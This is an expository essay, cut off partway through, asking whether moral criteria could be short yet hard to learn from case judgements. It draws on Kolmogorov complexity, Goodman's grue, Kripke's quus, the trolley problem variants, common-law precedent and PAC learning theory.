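# Are Moral Criteria Simple but Hard to Infer from Examples? Learning Ethics from Case Judgements

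## The question and the terms it needs

Learning ethics from cases means working out what makes acts right or wrong from verdicts on particular acts. Moral philosophers do this when they test a principle against examples, and children do something like it as they grow up. More recently, researchers have fitted statistical models to large collections of human verdicts. A short principle can produce verdicts that look disorderly, so the disorder that often appears in verdicts doesn't show that any principle behind them must be complicated. A learner can also have a great many verdicts and still fail to find the short principle that produced them.

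An example from *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), by Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, shows how easily verdicts shift. We learn that an act involves breaking a promise, and we judge it wrong. Then we learn that breaking the promise was necessary to save a life, and we judge the act right. Finally, we learn that many more people died because of the broken promise, and we judge the act wrong again.

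The promise is broken in all three descriptions, yet the verdict changes twice, so someone who tracked only promises would find no pattern. They might find one using a rule with two clauses: lose as few lives as possible; otherwise keep promises. "Otherwise" covers choices in which every option would lose the same number of lives.

| What the judge knows | Deaths from keeping the promise | Deaths from breaking it | Verdict on breaking it | Clause that decides |
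|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that there was a promise | 0 | 0 | Wrong | Promises |
| One life depends on breaking it | 1 | 0 | Right | Lives |
| Breaking it saves one person and kills many | 1 | Many | Wrong | Lives |

The rule yields all three verdicts, so the changes in verdict do not prove that the principle is complex. The third verdict is the same as the first, but for a different reason. By the third case the promise no longer matters, and the verdict depends only on the number of lives. A learner who saw only the verdicts "wrong, right, wrong" could not tell that the reasons differed.

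The verdicts do rule out one reading of "breaking a promise is wrong". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* distinguishes an absolute reading, on which every act of promise-breaking is wrong overall, from a contributory one, on which a broken promise counts against an act that may still be right on balance. The second verdict contradicts the absolute reading. All three fit the contributory reading, but it gives no verdict until someone specifies how much a promise weighs against a life. The two-clause rule does this in the crudest way, by always putting lives ahead of promises, which philosophers call a lexical ranking.

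The rule is a toy example, and the point doesn't depend on anyone believing it. A *moral criterion* is the condition that makes acts right or wrong, whether or not anyone can state it or uses it to decide. A *case judgement* is a verdict, such as "wrong" or "permissible", on one described act or choice. Each description gets its own judgement, so the example contains three case judgements even though the promise-breaker acts only once. A *feature* is a property of a case that a criterion may refer to, such as "a promise is broken" or the number of people who die.

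### How to measure the length of a criterion

The *description length* of a criterion is the length of the shortest program that computes it in a fixed language. Mathematicians call this Kolmogorov complexity, after Andrei Kolmogorov, who defined it in 1965 for strings of binary digits. In the notation of Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, the complexity of a string $x$ is

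$$C_U(x) = \min\{|p| : U(p) = x\}$$

where $U$ is the interpreter of some programming language, $p$ is a program, and $|p|$ is the program's length in bits.

A moral criterion can be written as a string. If twenty yes-or-no features describe every case (a count of lives would take up several of them), there are $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, possible cases. We can list these cases in a fixed order and write 1 for each wrong act and 0 for each permissible one. The criterion's description length is the length of the shortest program that prints the resulting string.

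A line or two of code can state the criterion that an act is wrong exactly when the seventh feature is present. At the other extreme, some criterion over the same twenty features has no statement shorter than a list of all its million verdicts. This is because, for every length $n$, there is a string of $n$ bits that no program shorter than $n$ bits can print, since there are fewer such programs than $n$-bit strings.

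One of the best-known disputes about the simplicity of ethics concerns theories near the short end of this scale. Heathwood (2015), in *Monism and Pluralism about Value*, contrasts monists, who think a single feature makes things good, with pluralists, who think several do. W. D. Ross, a pluralist, listed four goods: virtue, innocent pleasure, knowledge, and the matching of pleasure and pain to what people deserve. A program covering all four could still be far shorter than a million bits, unless the instructions for weighing them against each other were enormous.

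Description length depends on the language used. Someone could design a language that represents an entire moral theory with a single bit. But a universal language can run a program written for any other language if a fixed set of translation instructions is placed in front of it, a result Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Description lengths in two universal languages therefore differ by at most a constant, which is the same for every string.

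The constant may be large, though. Bauwens and colleagues quote Kolmogorov's guess that "reasonable" languages would disagree by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. That difference is negligible for the text of *War and Peace*, Kolmogorov's own example, but it could matter for the rule about lives and promises, which takes 54 characters of English, or 432 bits at eight bits a character. Comparing the lengths of two very short criteria therefore means little until someone fixes the language, but the gap between a few hundred bits and a million remains under any reasonable choice.

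Description length also cannot be computed by any program. Writing a short program for a criterion proves that the criterion is short. Proving that a criterion is long is much harder, because every computable lower bound on description length stays below some fixed value. Philosophers' failure to find a short criterion is therefore some evidence that none exists, but it is far from a proof.

English is a particularly bad language for measuring a moral criterion's complexity by its length. "Maximise happiness" has only two words, but the essay *Occam's Razor*, from the online forum LessWrong, explains that words are labels for concepts the listener already holds, so a word count leaves out the complexity of those concepts. In the essay's example, "Thor is angry" sounds like a simpler explanation of lightning than Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, but a program that simulates the equations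 is far shorter than one that simulates an angry mind.

The phrase "maximise happiness" is short because it leaves "happiness" undefined. A program for it would have to take a description of the world and return the amount of happiness in it. Its programmer would need to decide whether happiness is the same thing as pleasure, and whether intellectual pleasures are worth more than equally intense and lasting pleasures of the senses, as John Stuart Mill claimed. If the population can change, she would also have to choose between total and average happiness.

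We can keep track of this with Kolmogorov's full definition, which measures the complexity of $x$ given $y$ as the length of the shortest program that produces $x$ from the input $y$. Let $y$ be the concepts a learner already has. "Maximise happiness" may be very short given a working concept of happiness and very long without one. An adult who judges cases already has the concepts of happiness, a promise and a death, but a newly built machine may have none of them. If the concept of happiness has no short program, the two-word principle supports the complexity-of-value thesis, the view that no short program captures what people value.

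### Standards and guides

A criterion can be short and still not help someone make a decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) distinguishes *standards*, which explain why acts are right or wrong, from *guides*, which people ought to follow when they deliberate. It compares them to two pieces of stock market advice. "Buy low and sell high" may be a complete account of what success consists in, but it doesn't tell an investor what to buy, because she can't tell whether the current price is low. She can act on "Have a diversified portfolio", even though it explains much less.

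A moral criterion is a standard that gives the necessary and sufficient conditions for an act to be right, whether or not the agent can tell in advance that the act meets them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the word this way in its entry on consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their consequences. A criterion need not be a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing what to do. Similarly, the laws of physics govern a golf ball's flight, but golfers don't calculate forces before they swing. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, used this distinction to answer critics who objected that nobody can work out all the consequences of an act. He argued that their objection applies to decision procedures, not to the claim about what makes acts right. Kant, however, seems to have meant his categorical imperative, the demand to act only on maxims one could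 will as universal law, both to explain rightness and to guide choice.

The length of a guide is poor evidence about the length of the standard behind it. Utilitarians, for example, hold that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness or welfare. They usually treat the many maxims of everyday morality as rules of thumb that work well enough for ordinary people, so they have one short standard and a long, untidy collection of guides.

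This matters for learning because people may judge by their guides. Someone brought up on "keep your promises" may judge a new case by that maxim, and her verdict is then evidence about the maxim. When the maxim and the criterion agree, as they might on almost every case she meets, a learner cannot tell from her verdicts which of the two she used.

### Four possible answers

The question of whether morality is simple is therefore two questions: is its criterion short or long, and do case judgements reveal it or hide it? Cases reveal a criterion when a learner could recover it from a realistic number of them, with the methods and time available. Mistaken verdicts can hide it, and so can correct ones if too many rival criteria fit them or the search for the right one takes too long. The answers combine in four ways, and at least one philosophical view comes close to each combination.

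The first possible answer is that the criterion is short and the cases reveal it. Its main premise comes from R. M. Hare, a utilitarian. The encyclopedia entry on consequentialism cites him for the idea that moral intuitions evolved to lead people to acts that maximise utility, at least in likely circumstances. If that is right, verdicts on everyday cases match a short criterion, and a learner who studied enough of them would have some chance of finding it. The entry gives this idea as a reason to trust intuition in daily life, so using it to find the criterion goes beyond the entry. The problem of the maxims also remains, because they fit everyday verdicts too.

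Other utilitarians keep the short criterion and think that people's verdicts obscure it. Their test case is Transplant, which philosophers have discussed since the 1960s. Five hospital patients will die unless each receives a different organ. A surgeon could save them by secretly killing a healthy man who has come in for routine tests and whose tissue matches all five. Most people find the operation abominable. A utilitarian criterion seems to require it, and so does the toy rule about lives and promises, since one person would die instead of five.

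Timothy Sprigge replied in 1965 that intuitions evolved to fit normal situations and should not be trusted in a situation as strange as this. This is very nearly Hare's premise, but it supports the opposite answer when the learner's sample consists of strange cases. Philosophers' examples tend to be strange because they are often designed to separate considerations that normally occur together.

Heathwood describes other ways monists explain away unwelcome intuitions. People may mistake a reliable means to pleasure, such as knowledge, for something good in itself, or it may have been advantageous to believe in several basic goods whether or not there is more than one. He warns that such explanations could discredit every intuition about value. This would be a serious problem for utilitarians, because their belief that happiness is good also seems to be an intuition.

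Jackson, Pettit and Smith hold that cases can reveal the criterion even if it is long. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out their reasoning, which starts from the concept of a game. Given enough examples of games, people can tell whether an unfamiliar activity is a game, although hardly anyone has tried to say what all games have in common. Jackson, Pettit and Smith take this ability to show that people have learned a pattern, which may be enormously complex. The same would hold for people's ability to apply "wrong" to new cases.

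Jay Garfield objects that human minds are limited and can learn a pattern only if it is short and clear. If he is right, no human learner could be in the position Jackson, Pettit and Smith describe. They can answer that people plainly do judge new cases, and that people's inability to state a pattern doesn't show that they haven't grasped it. Tsu thinks they still need to explain how anyone grasps a pattern that large. Part of this is an empirical question about how complicated a pattern people can learn from examples.

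The remaining possibility is that the criterion is both long and hard to infer from cases. Richard Holton's position comes closest to this. It is a mild form of particularism, the view that morality does not rest on principles. Holton accepts that some principle explains each moral truth, but denies that any finite set of principles explains them all. A learner who had recovered the principle behind every case so far might then meet a new case that none of those principles covered. However, Holton's claim is about explanation, and does not by itself show that the criterion is long. A very short program can generate an infinite set, such as the even numbers, so the criterion is long on his view only if no short program generates the principles.

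## How a set of judged cases leaves the principle open

Even if all the verdicts a learner has are correct, several criteria may fit them all yet imply different verdicts on the next case. Philosophers call this *underdetermination*. How serious it is depends on what the learner assumes about the criterion before she starts, which is easiest to see if she assumes nothing.

### Counting the criteria

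Suppose five yes-or-no features describe every case: a promise is broken, someone dies, the agent meant harm, the victim consented, and the agent profits. There are then $2^5 = 32$ types of case. A criterion labels each type "wrong" or "permissible", so there are $2^{32}$ possible criteria, or about 4.3 billion.

Now a judge gives verdicts on 20 of the 32 types. Each verdict eliminates the half of the remaining criteria that disagree with it. After all 20, $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ criteria remain, one for each way of assigning verdicts to the 12 unjudged types. For any unjudged type, 2,048 of these criteria classify it as wrong and 2,048 as permissible. A learner who follows the majority of the remaining criteria therefore gets a tie on every type she hasn't seen judged. Even after 31 verdicts, two criteria would remain, and they would disagree about the last type.

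In general, $n$ features give $2^n$ types of case and $2^{2^n}$ criteria, and judging $m$ types leaves

$$2^{\,2^n - m}$$

criteria. With twenty features, a judge who decided one type a minute for eight hours a day would need about six years to get through all 1,048,576. A learner who stopped her after the first million would have $2^{48{,}576}$ criteria left to choose from.

The ties arise because the learner treats every criterion alike. If she considered only criteria that depend on at most one of the five features, she would start with 12 candidates, and four well-chosen cases would always be enough to find the right one, provided it was among the 12. She could also keep all 4.3 billion and break ties by choosing the shortest criterion that fits the verdicts. Either policy might be sensible, but she can't get it from the verdicts themselves.

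### Grue, and a moral version of it

People don't usually notice these ties. Someone who has seen a thousand green emeralds expects the next one to be green, but her evidence fits other predictions equally well. Nelson Goodman showed this in *Fact, Fiction and Forecast* (1955) by inventing the word "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before a certain future time $t$ and it is green, or if nobody examines it before $t$ and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green". But if all emeralds are grue, any emerald that nobody examines before $t$ is blue.

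Goodman argued that whether "grue" seems a contrived word with a date in its definition depends on the language we start with. People who grew up with "grue" and its partner "bleen", which covers things that are blue if examined before $t$ and green otherwise, would have to define our "green" as "grue if examined before $t$, and bleen otherwise". To them, "green" would be the word with a date in its definition. Description length also depends on the language, and this matters here because both hypotheses are only a few words long.

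Goodman's solution was to prefer "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in far more past predictions. This may be adequate for emeralds, but it is less satisfactory in ethics, where a society's best-entrenched words may reflect its prejudices.

We can build a moral analogue by calling an act "crong" if someone judges it before the year 2100 and it is wrong, or if nobody judges it before then and it is permissible. If every act of gratuitous cruelty judged so far was wrong, then every one was also crong. The principle "All gratuitous cruelty is crong" therefore fits those verdicts, but it implies that such cruelty is permissible if nobody judges it before 2100.

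Most philosophers would reject this at once because they think the date of a judgement can't matter morally. R. M. Hare, for instance, held that people contradict themselves if they judge two situations differently while admitting that the situations share all their universal descriptive properties, and dates are not universal properties. But banning dates doesn't remove the problem, because we can build similar rival rules from features that could plausibly matter morally but happen not to vary in the sample. Philosophers' rescue cases usually weigh one life against five. Both "never push someone to his death to save others" and "never push someone to his death to save others, unless at least a million would otherwise die" fit the usual verdicts on these cases. Some philosophers, called threshold deontologists, defend exceptions like the one in the second rule because they hold that duties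 give way when enough is at stake. So a learner can't dismiss a rule merely because it makes an exception outside the range of her cases.

### Continuing a series

She might ask the judge which rule he has in mind, but a puzzle about arithmetic suggests that his answer won't settle the matter. In Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), a pupil learns to write the series 2, 4, 6, 8 and continues correctly up to 1000, but then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When his teacher objects, the pupil insists that he went on in the same way.

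Saul Kripke turned this into a sceptical argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Kripke defines a function called "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Someone now asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic replies that by "plus" you have always meant quus, so you should have answered 5. All your past sums fit his suggestion. You can say you were following the rule for counting two heaps together, but the sceptic will ask what you meant by "count", since your past uses of that word are finite too.

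Goodman asks which prediction to draw from the evidence, and he takes for granted that we know what "green" and "grue" mean. Kripke asks what fact makes it true that a speaker meant one rule and not another. If there is no such fact, the judge is no better able than the learner to say which rule he meant. The judge can repeat that he condemns acts because they are cruel, but his past uses of "cruel" fit many rules for using the word.

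Kripke has two objections to the idea that what a judge *would* say about cases he hasn't met determines which principle he is following. First, people's dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long for anyone to take in. Second, people are disposed to make mistakes, and to call an answer a mistake we must already know which rule the speaker was following. Kripke's proposal, which he drew from Wittgenstein, was to stop looking for a fact about the individual and ask whether a community accepts that person's answers as going on in the same way.

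None of this shows that there is no moral criterion, because Kripke's puzzle concerns what people mean when they say "wrong" and not what makes acts wrong. But a learner who works from verdicts has to get to the criterion by way of those meanings. (Before Kripke's book appeared, John McDowell had already drawn on Wittgenstein's remarks about rules to argue about whether moral judgement applies principles at all.)

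### Three principles and the trolley cases

Moral philosophers work from verdicts on a handful of invented cases rather than from tables of features. When two principles fit all the verdicts, they invent another case. Philippa Foot began the best-known series in 1967 with a runaway trolley, and *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985) added most of the variations below.

In Switch, a trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Thomson thinks he may turn it. In Footbridge, the only way to stop the trolley is to shove a very heavy man off a bridge into its path, and everyone she asked said this would be wrong. Loop is like Switch, except that the side track curves round and rejoins the main one. If the body of the man on the side track didn't stop the trolley, it would come back and hit the five from the other side. Thomson thinks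 the bystander may turn the trolley here too, because she can't believe that an extra bit of track makes a major moral difference.

Two obvious principles each get one of the cases wrong. "Minimise deaths" requires the shove in Footbridge. "Killing one is worse than letting five die", which Thomson takes from Foot's discussion, forbids turning the trolley in Switch, because a bystander who does nothing kills nobody. Three other principles get both cases right.

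The doctrine of double effect allows an agent to cause harm as a foreseen side effect of achieving a proportionate good, if there is no better way to achieve that good. It doesn't allow him to intend the harm as a means. Liao (2008) explains in *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect* that the bystander in Switch only foresees the death, whereas someone who pushes a man in front of a trolley intends the trolley to hit him.

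Thomson's own principle, labeled "redirection" in the table below, allows an agent to redirect something that already threatens five people so that it threatens one instead, as long as the means he uses don't themselves infringe that person's rights. Shoving a man off a bridge infringes his rights even if he lands unhurt. Turning a trolley onto another track doesn't itself infringe anyone's rights, so the bystander who turned it would not have wronged the man on that track if it somehow missed him.

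The last candidate is the crude rule that killing one person to save five is wrong if the killer uses force on the victim's body and permissible otherwise.

| Case | Thomson's verdict | Double effect | Redirection | Bodily force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
| Footbridge | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Loop | Permissible | Wrong | Permissible | Permissible |
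| Handrail | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Permissible |
| Hospital | Wrong | Permissible | Wrong | Permissible |

Loop separates double effect from the other two. The bystander in Loop needs the trolley to hit the man, because turning it would save nobody if the man vanished just before being hit. The surgeon in Transplant likewise needs the healthy visitor's organs.

In Thomson's Handrail case, the heavy man is leaning on a low rail, and an agent can topple him off the bridge by wobbling it, without touching him. Thomson thinks this is no better than shoving him, which counts against the rule about bodily force. The case is also a problem for her own principle, since wobbling a handrail infringes nobody's rights. She replies that an agent's means include everything he must succeed in doing to reach his end, which here includes toppling the man off the bridge.

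In Foot's Hospital case, doctors can save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but this will release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient whom they can't move. Double effect seems to permit this, because the death is a side effect. Thomson thinks it plainly wrong, and redirection forbids it, because the fumes are a new threat. In her variant, fumes from a neighbouring building are already drifting towards the five, and she thinks it permissible to deflect them towards the one.

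So redirection is the only one of the three that fits every row. The fit is less impressive because Thomson shaped the principle around cases like these. She also had to keep adjusting it. Suppose the bystander can reach the switch only by crossing the one man's land without permission, or can throw it only with the man's nailfile. Either act infringes one of his rights, so the principle as stated forbids turning the trolley. Thomson wasn't sure what to think, but other people told her that the bystander clearly may turn it, and she suggested that only infringements of particularly stringent rights count. This handles the nailfile case but doesn't specify how stringent a right has to be. She also admitted that it wasn't clear to her why redirecting threats should be specially exempt at all.

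The result also depends on verdicts that may not be stable. In a blog post quoted by Improbable Research, Liao reported that people's intuitions about Loop vary with the context in which they encounter it. If turning the trolley in Loop is wrong, redirection gives the wrong verdict there, and Hospital is the only remaining case against double effect. Defenders of double effect can also accept Thomson's verdict and amend the doctrine. Frances Kamm does something like this by distinguishing what an agent does *in order to* bring about an effect from what he does *because* the effect will occur. On her view, the bystander in Loop turns the trolley because it will hit the man, but not in order to hit him.

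Thomson changed her mind even about Switch. In *Turning the Trolley* (2008), she argued that the bystander may not turn the trolley, which removes her original objection to "killing one is worse than letting five die". Psychologists who think people have an unconscious moral grammar rely on many of the same cases, but they ask which rules people use, not which are correct.

### Rivals that no case can separate

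Disagreements like these can be settled, at least in principle, by finding a case on which the rival principles differ and judging it correctly. Even "crong" would fail this test in 2100. But some rival principles agree about every possible case, so no number of verdicts could decide between them.

The standard example starts with a duty-based theory that forbids killing one person even to stop someone else from killing five. A consequentialist who counts all killings alike disagrees, because one killing is a better outcome than five. But she can instead rank outcomes differently for each agent, so that an outcome in which the agent kills one person is worse than one in which someone else kills five. Refusing to kill then leads to the better outcome on the agent's ranking, so both theories forbid the killing. Philosophers call this consequentializing a theory.

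The ranking may need more adjustment than that, as another of Thomson's cases shows. Suppose the surgeon in Transplant poisoned the five patients himself some time ago and now repents. If they die, he will have killed five people, but if he cuts up the healthy visitor to save them, he will have killed only one. On a ranking that only counted his own killings, operating would be better, yet Thomson thinks he plainly must not operate. The consequentialist can make her theory match the duty-based one again by giving extra weight to a killing he would commit now.

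Philosophers disagree about whether every duty-based theory can be restated this way, and about whether a ranking built to reproduce such a theory's verdicts still counts as consequentialist. Where the restatement succeeds, both theories give the same verdict on every case. Their verdicts form the same string of ones and zeros and so have the same description length, and a learner who only wants to predict verdicts can use either theory. The theories still differ on why the surgeon must not operate. The duty-based theory's reason is what he owes the visitor, while the restated theory's reason is that the outcome is worse by the surgeon's ranking.

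Other kinds of judgement might help here. Some people who think the bystander in Switch may turn the trolley still feel uneasy about it. Thomson thinks they are right to, because the bystander wrongs the man on the side track, though permissibly, by making him give up his life for a rescue he never volunteered for. This explanation fits naturally with a theory about what people owe each other. A consequentialist could answer that the unease is just a useful reluctance to kill, which it would be unwise to train out of people. I don't think the unease settles the dispute, but it is evidence of a sort, and a learner who recorded only "wrong" or "permissible" would lose it.

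### What courts take from decided cases

Judges in common-law countries such as England and the United States have to draw general norms from particular decisions. Unlike our learner, they have a published explanation to go with each verdict. Even so, lawyers have argued for generations about how to tell what a case decided.

The part of a decision that binds later courts is its *ratio decidendi*, Latin for "the reason for deciding". Other remarks in the judgment, called *obiter dicta*, are not binding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* illustrates the difficulty of identifying the ratio with the case of a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it. The court held the manufacturer liable, though she had no contract with it. The decision could equally rest on a principle about drinks,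 things people consume, articles for human use, or anything that can injure someone if its maker is careless. In 1935 the Privy Council relied on the decision when it held a manufacturer liable for woollen underwear that had given a man dermatitis, so the principle could no longer be confined to food and drink.

Part of the argument is about what "ratio decidendi" means. J. L. Montrose distinguished the rule that a judge states as the basis for his decision from the rule that actually binds later courts, and accused A. W. B. Simpson of confusing them. Simpson replied in *The Ratio Decidendi of a Case* (1958). The distinction matters to a learner, who can read a stated rule in the judgment but may have to infer a binding one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, judges very rarely identify the ratio in their judgments, and when they do, their exact wording isn't binding.

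Arthur Goodhart proposed looking at the decision together with the facts the judge treated as material. Lücke considers this the best explanation so far, but finds both "material" and "facts" ambiguous. "Facts" might mean classes of facts, such as "an article for human use", from which later courts deduce results. Or it might mean the actual facts, such as the bottle and the snail, which later courts compare with their own cases by analogy. Lücke prefers the actual facts, and takes "material" to mean important for justifying the decision. If he is right, a court can use the snail case without first choosing one of the four readings.

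A further difficulty is that courts can *distinguish* a precedent, which means declining to follow it because the new case differs in some way, even though it falls under the old ratio. The encyclopedia gives two formal limits on this. The new ruling must keep all the factors in the old ratio and add to them, and it must still support the result of the old case. It is odd for a rule to bind people who are free to add exceptions to it. Lamond (2005) concludes in *Do precedents create rules?* that they don't. On his account, a precedent is a decision about the balance of reasons in one case, and later courts must treat that decision as correct.

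John Horty defends a more exact version of this idea in *Supporting the Reason Model*, a chapter of his book *The Logic of Precedent*. In his *reason model*, each relevant fact is a factor that favours one side. Suppose a court decides for the plaintiff because of a set of factors $R$, although a set of factors $D$ favoured the defendant. The decision gives $R$, and any larger set of plaintiff's factors that includes $R$, priority over $D$ and every part of $D$. A later court may decide as it likes, provided its decision doesn't reverse a priority established by earlier cases.

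In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a trustee wrongly gives away property that he holds for the plaintiff, who sues the recipient to get it back. Three factors favour the plaintiff: the recipient received trust property, the transfer was a breach of trust, and the recipient didn't pay. Three favour the recipient: the trustee had good title, he had the power to transfer the property, and the recipient acted in good faith. The court cites all three of the plaintiff's factors and orders the recipient to return the property.

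Now suppose a second recipient also got trust property for nothing, in breach of trust, from a trustee with good title and the power to transfer it, but she knew about the breach. Only title and power favour her. To let her keep the property, the court would have to rank one or both of these above the plaintiff's three factors. In the first case, the court ranked those three above title, power and good faith together, so it is now bound to decide for the plaintiff.

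A third recipient acted in good faith, like the first, but she has also used the property as security for a loan and would be worse off if she had to give it back. No earlier court has weighed that kind of reliance against other factors. The court may hold that it outweighs the plaintiff's three factors and let her keep the property, or hold that it doesn't. Both decisions are consistent with the precedent, and either will add a new priority for later courts to respect. Horty shows that this freedom to decide either way is equivalent to the freedom to distinguish within the two formal limits, once those limits are stated precisely.

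The three cases involve seven factors, so the counting argument gives 128 types of case. A bare verdict on the first case would settle one type. In Horty's model, the same decision settles the eight types that have all three of the plaintiff's factors, no reliance, and any combination of title, power and good faith. The reasons help, but most of the gain comes from assuming that the court already knows which facts count as factors and which side each one favours.

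In *The Snake and the Roundabout*, Kellogg imagines a court that does not yet know which features of a case are relevant. Ms Quickly dashes into one of the first English roundabouts, before any right-of-way rule exists, and a lorry hits her. Her barrister can cite her clean driving record, the fact that she was late for church, and the lorry's cargo of scandalous literature. The other side can point out that she is rich and the driver is poor, or turn her own points against her ("she should have known better"). On Kellogg's account, drivers gradually adopt cautious habits, courts stop listening to arguments about churches and cargoes, and the authorities eventually adopt a rule that traffic already in the roundabout has priority. The relevant features were given in the counting argument, but here people have to work them out from the cases too.

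But drivers and courts in this story are also *making* a rule, and they could have made a different one. Until the 1980s, for example, most French roundabouts gave priority to entering cars. Precedents likewise partly constitute the law, and in modern common law a lower court must follow a higher court's decision even if it was wrong when it was made. A moral judgement has no such authority. If Thomson was wrong about Loop in 1985, her verdict didn't make turning the trolley permissible, and it would have misled a learner who fitted a criterion to it.

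## Why a short rule can be hard to learn

A learner who gives every possible criterion equal weight can't predict the verdict on a case she hasn't seen judged, because the criteria that fit the verdicts she has seen split evenly on it. To learn from verdicts, she has to assume something about the criterion. Learning theory, a branch of computer science, studies how many fewer judged cases she needs under a given assumption. The number she needs is often small. For some kinds of rule over twenty features, a few hundred verdicts are enough. But these results hold only under certain conditions, which a learner of ethics may not meet even if the rule she is looking for can be written in one line.

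### Probably approximately correct

Leslie Valiant published the standard framework in 1984. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) introduces it with a child who looks through a picture book while an adult tells her which animals are dogs. In a moral version, the learner receives cases drawn at random from some source, each with a correct verdict. Her *hypothesis class* is the set of criteria she can consider, and the framework assumes that it includes the true criterion. She picks any criterion in the class that fits all the verdicts so far, then uses it to judge new cases from the same source.

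Some types of case may be so rare that she never meets one, so the framework lets her misjudge a small share $\varepsilon$ of the new cases. Her sample may also be unrepresentative by chance, so the framework allows a small probability $\delta$ that she does worse than that. A criterion that meets this standard is *probably approximately correct*, or PAC. The number of judged cases she needs to find one is the *sample complexity* of the class.

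To work out this number, call a criterion bad if it misjudges more than a share $\varepsilon$ of cases. A bad criterion gives the right verdict on a random case with probability below $1-\varepsilon$, so it survives $m$ independent cases with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. If the class contains $|H|$ criteria, at most $|H|$ of them are bad. The chance that at least one bad criterion survives can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, so it is below

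$$|H|(1-\varepsilon)^m \le |H|e^{-\varepsilon m}.$$

The learner wants this to be no more than $\delta$. Taking logarithms and solving for $m$ gives

$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

With that many cases, the sample probably eliminates every bad criterion, so she can safely pick any that is left. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) presents this result as a partial reply to David Hume, who asked what grounds we have for expecting the future to resemble the past. The result describes a range of situations in which learning from past cases provably works with high probability.

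Here are the numbers for twenty features, with both tolerances at 0.05:

| Hypothesis class | Criteria in the class | Cases that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Parity rules | $2^{20}$, about 1.05 million | 338 |
| "Wrong if all of these hold" | $3^{20}$, about 3.5 billion | 500 |
| Every possible criterion | $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ | About 14.5 million |

A parity rule picks out some of the features and classifies an act as wrong when an odd number of them are present. Each of the 20 features is either in the rule or out of it, so there are $2^{20}$ parity rules. In an "all of these" rule, each feature must be present, must be absent or doesn't matter, so there are $3^{20}$ such rules. The second class is over three thousand times larger than the first but needs only 162 more cases, because the bound grows with the logarithm of the number of rules. The bound in the last row is useless, since only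 1,048,576 types of case exist.

Finding an "all of these" rule is also quick. Servedio describes a method that starts with every possible requirement and crosses off any that a wrong act doesn't meet. Suppose an act is wrong exactly when someone dies who did not consent, and the learner tracks the five features from the counting argument. The first wrong act she sees is a contract killing by someone who meant harm, made a profit and broke no promise. The second is a death caused by a drunk driver who broke a promise not to drink, meant no harm and gained nothing. Neither victim consented, but the two acts differ on promises, intention and profit, so none of these can be a requirement. Only the death and the lack of consent remain, and she has the rule after two cases.

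### A small class is not a short criterion

The term $\ln|H|$ in the bound measures the complexity of the whole class, not of any one member (Schapire and Cofer 2018, *COS 511*, Princeton lecture notes), so the bound is the same however short the true criterion is. Schapire showed his students why this matters by asking them to guess labels of 0 or 1 for the numbers from 1 to 30. The student who did best on the first ten numbers got 80% of them right, but only 60% of the next ten. Schapire had produced the labels by tossing coins. With enough guesses, one will fit the first ten labels well by luck, but nobody could expect to get more than half of any new labels right.

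So the shortness of the true criterion doesn't help a learner who is equally willing to pick any other criterion that fits. To benefit from it, she has to assume that the criterion is short. The rule about lives and promises takes 432 bits of English, and there are fewer than $2^{433}$ strings of that length or less. If she considers only rules of at most that length, 6,063 cases suffice. That is a lot of verdicts for one person to give, but far fewer than 14.5 million.

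Each extra bit of length adds about 14 cases at these tolerances. If a rule is 300 bits longer in one reasonable language than in another, a learner using the first language may need about 4,200 more cases. Aaronson makes a similar point about "grue", that starting with the wrong basic words usually matters less as the learning problem grows.

### Searching for the rule

The bound applies to a learner who has already found a rule that fits her cases, but it doesn't tell her how to find one. She could write about $10^{130}$ different rules in 432 bits, far too many to test. Stenseke (2023) applies PAC learning to ethics in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* and notes that the framework does not account for how much computation finding a rule may take. *Computational hardness* means that the cases are enough to determine the criterion, but no known method finds it in feasible time.

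Parity rules may be easy or hard to find, depending on whether the judge makes mistakes. Suppose a rule uses some of three features, A, B and C, and an act is wrong if it has an odd number of the features in the rule. An act with A and B is wrong, and an act with B and C is permissible. The learner can combine these acts by keeping the features that appear in exactly one of them, A and C. Odd plus even is odd, so an act with A and C would be wrong, although she has never seen one. If she then finds that an act with only C is wrong, C must be in the rule. B must be in it too, because the act with B and C is permissible, and A can't be, because the act with A and B is wrong.

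With twenty features, she needs twenty cases, none of which is a combination of the others. If every mixture of features is equally likely, 25 random cases will include twenty such cases about 97% of the time. The 338 in the table applies to any source of cases, even one that favors some mixtures over others. A computer can then solve for the rule almost instantly by Gaussian elimination, the standard method for simultaneous equations.

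Now suppose that the judge sometimes slips at random. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, show how the errors pile up when the learner combines verdicts. If the judge errs with probability $\eta$, a sum of $s$ verdicts is right with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-2\eta)^s.$$

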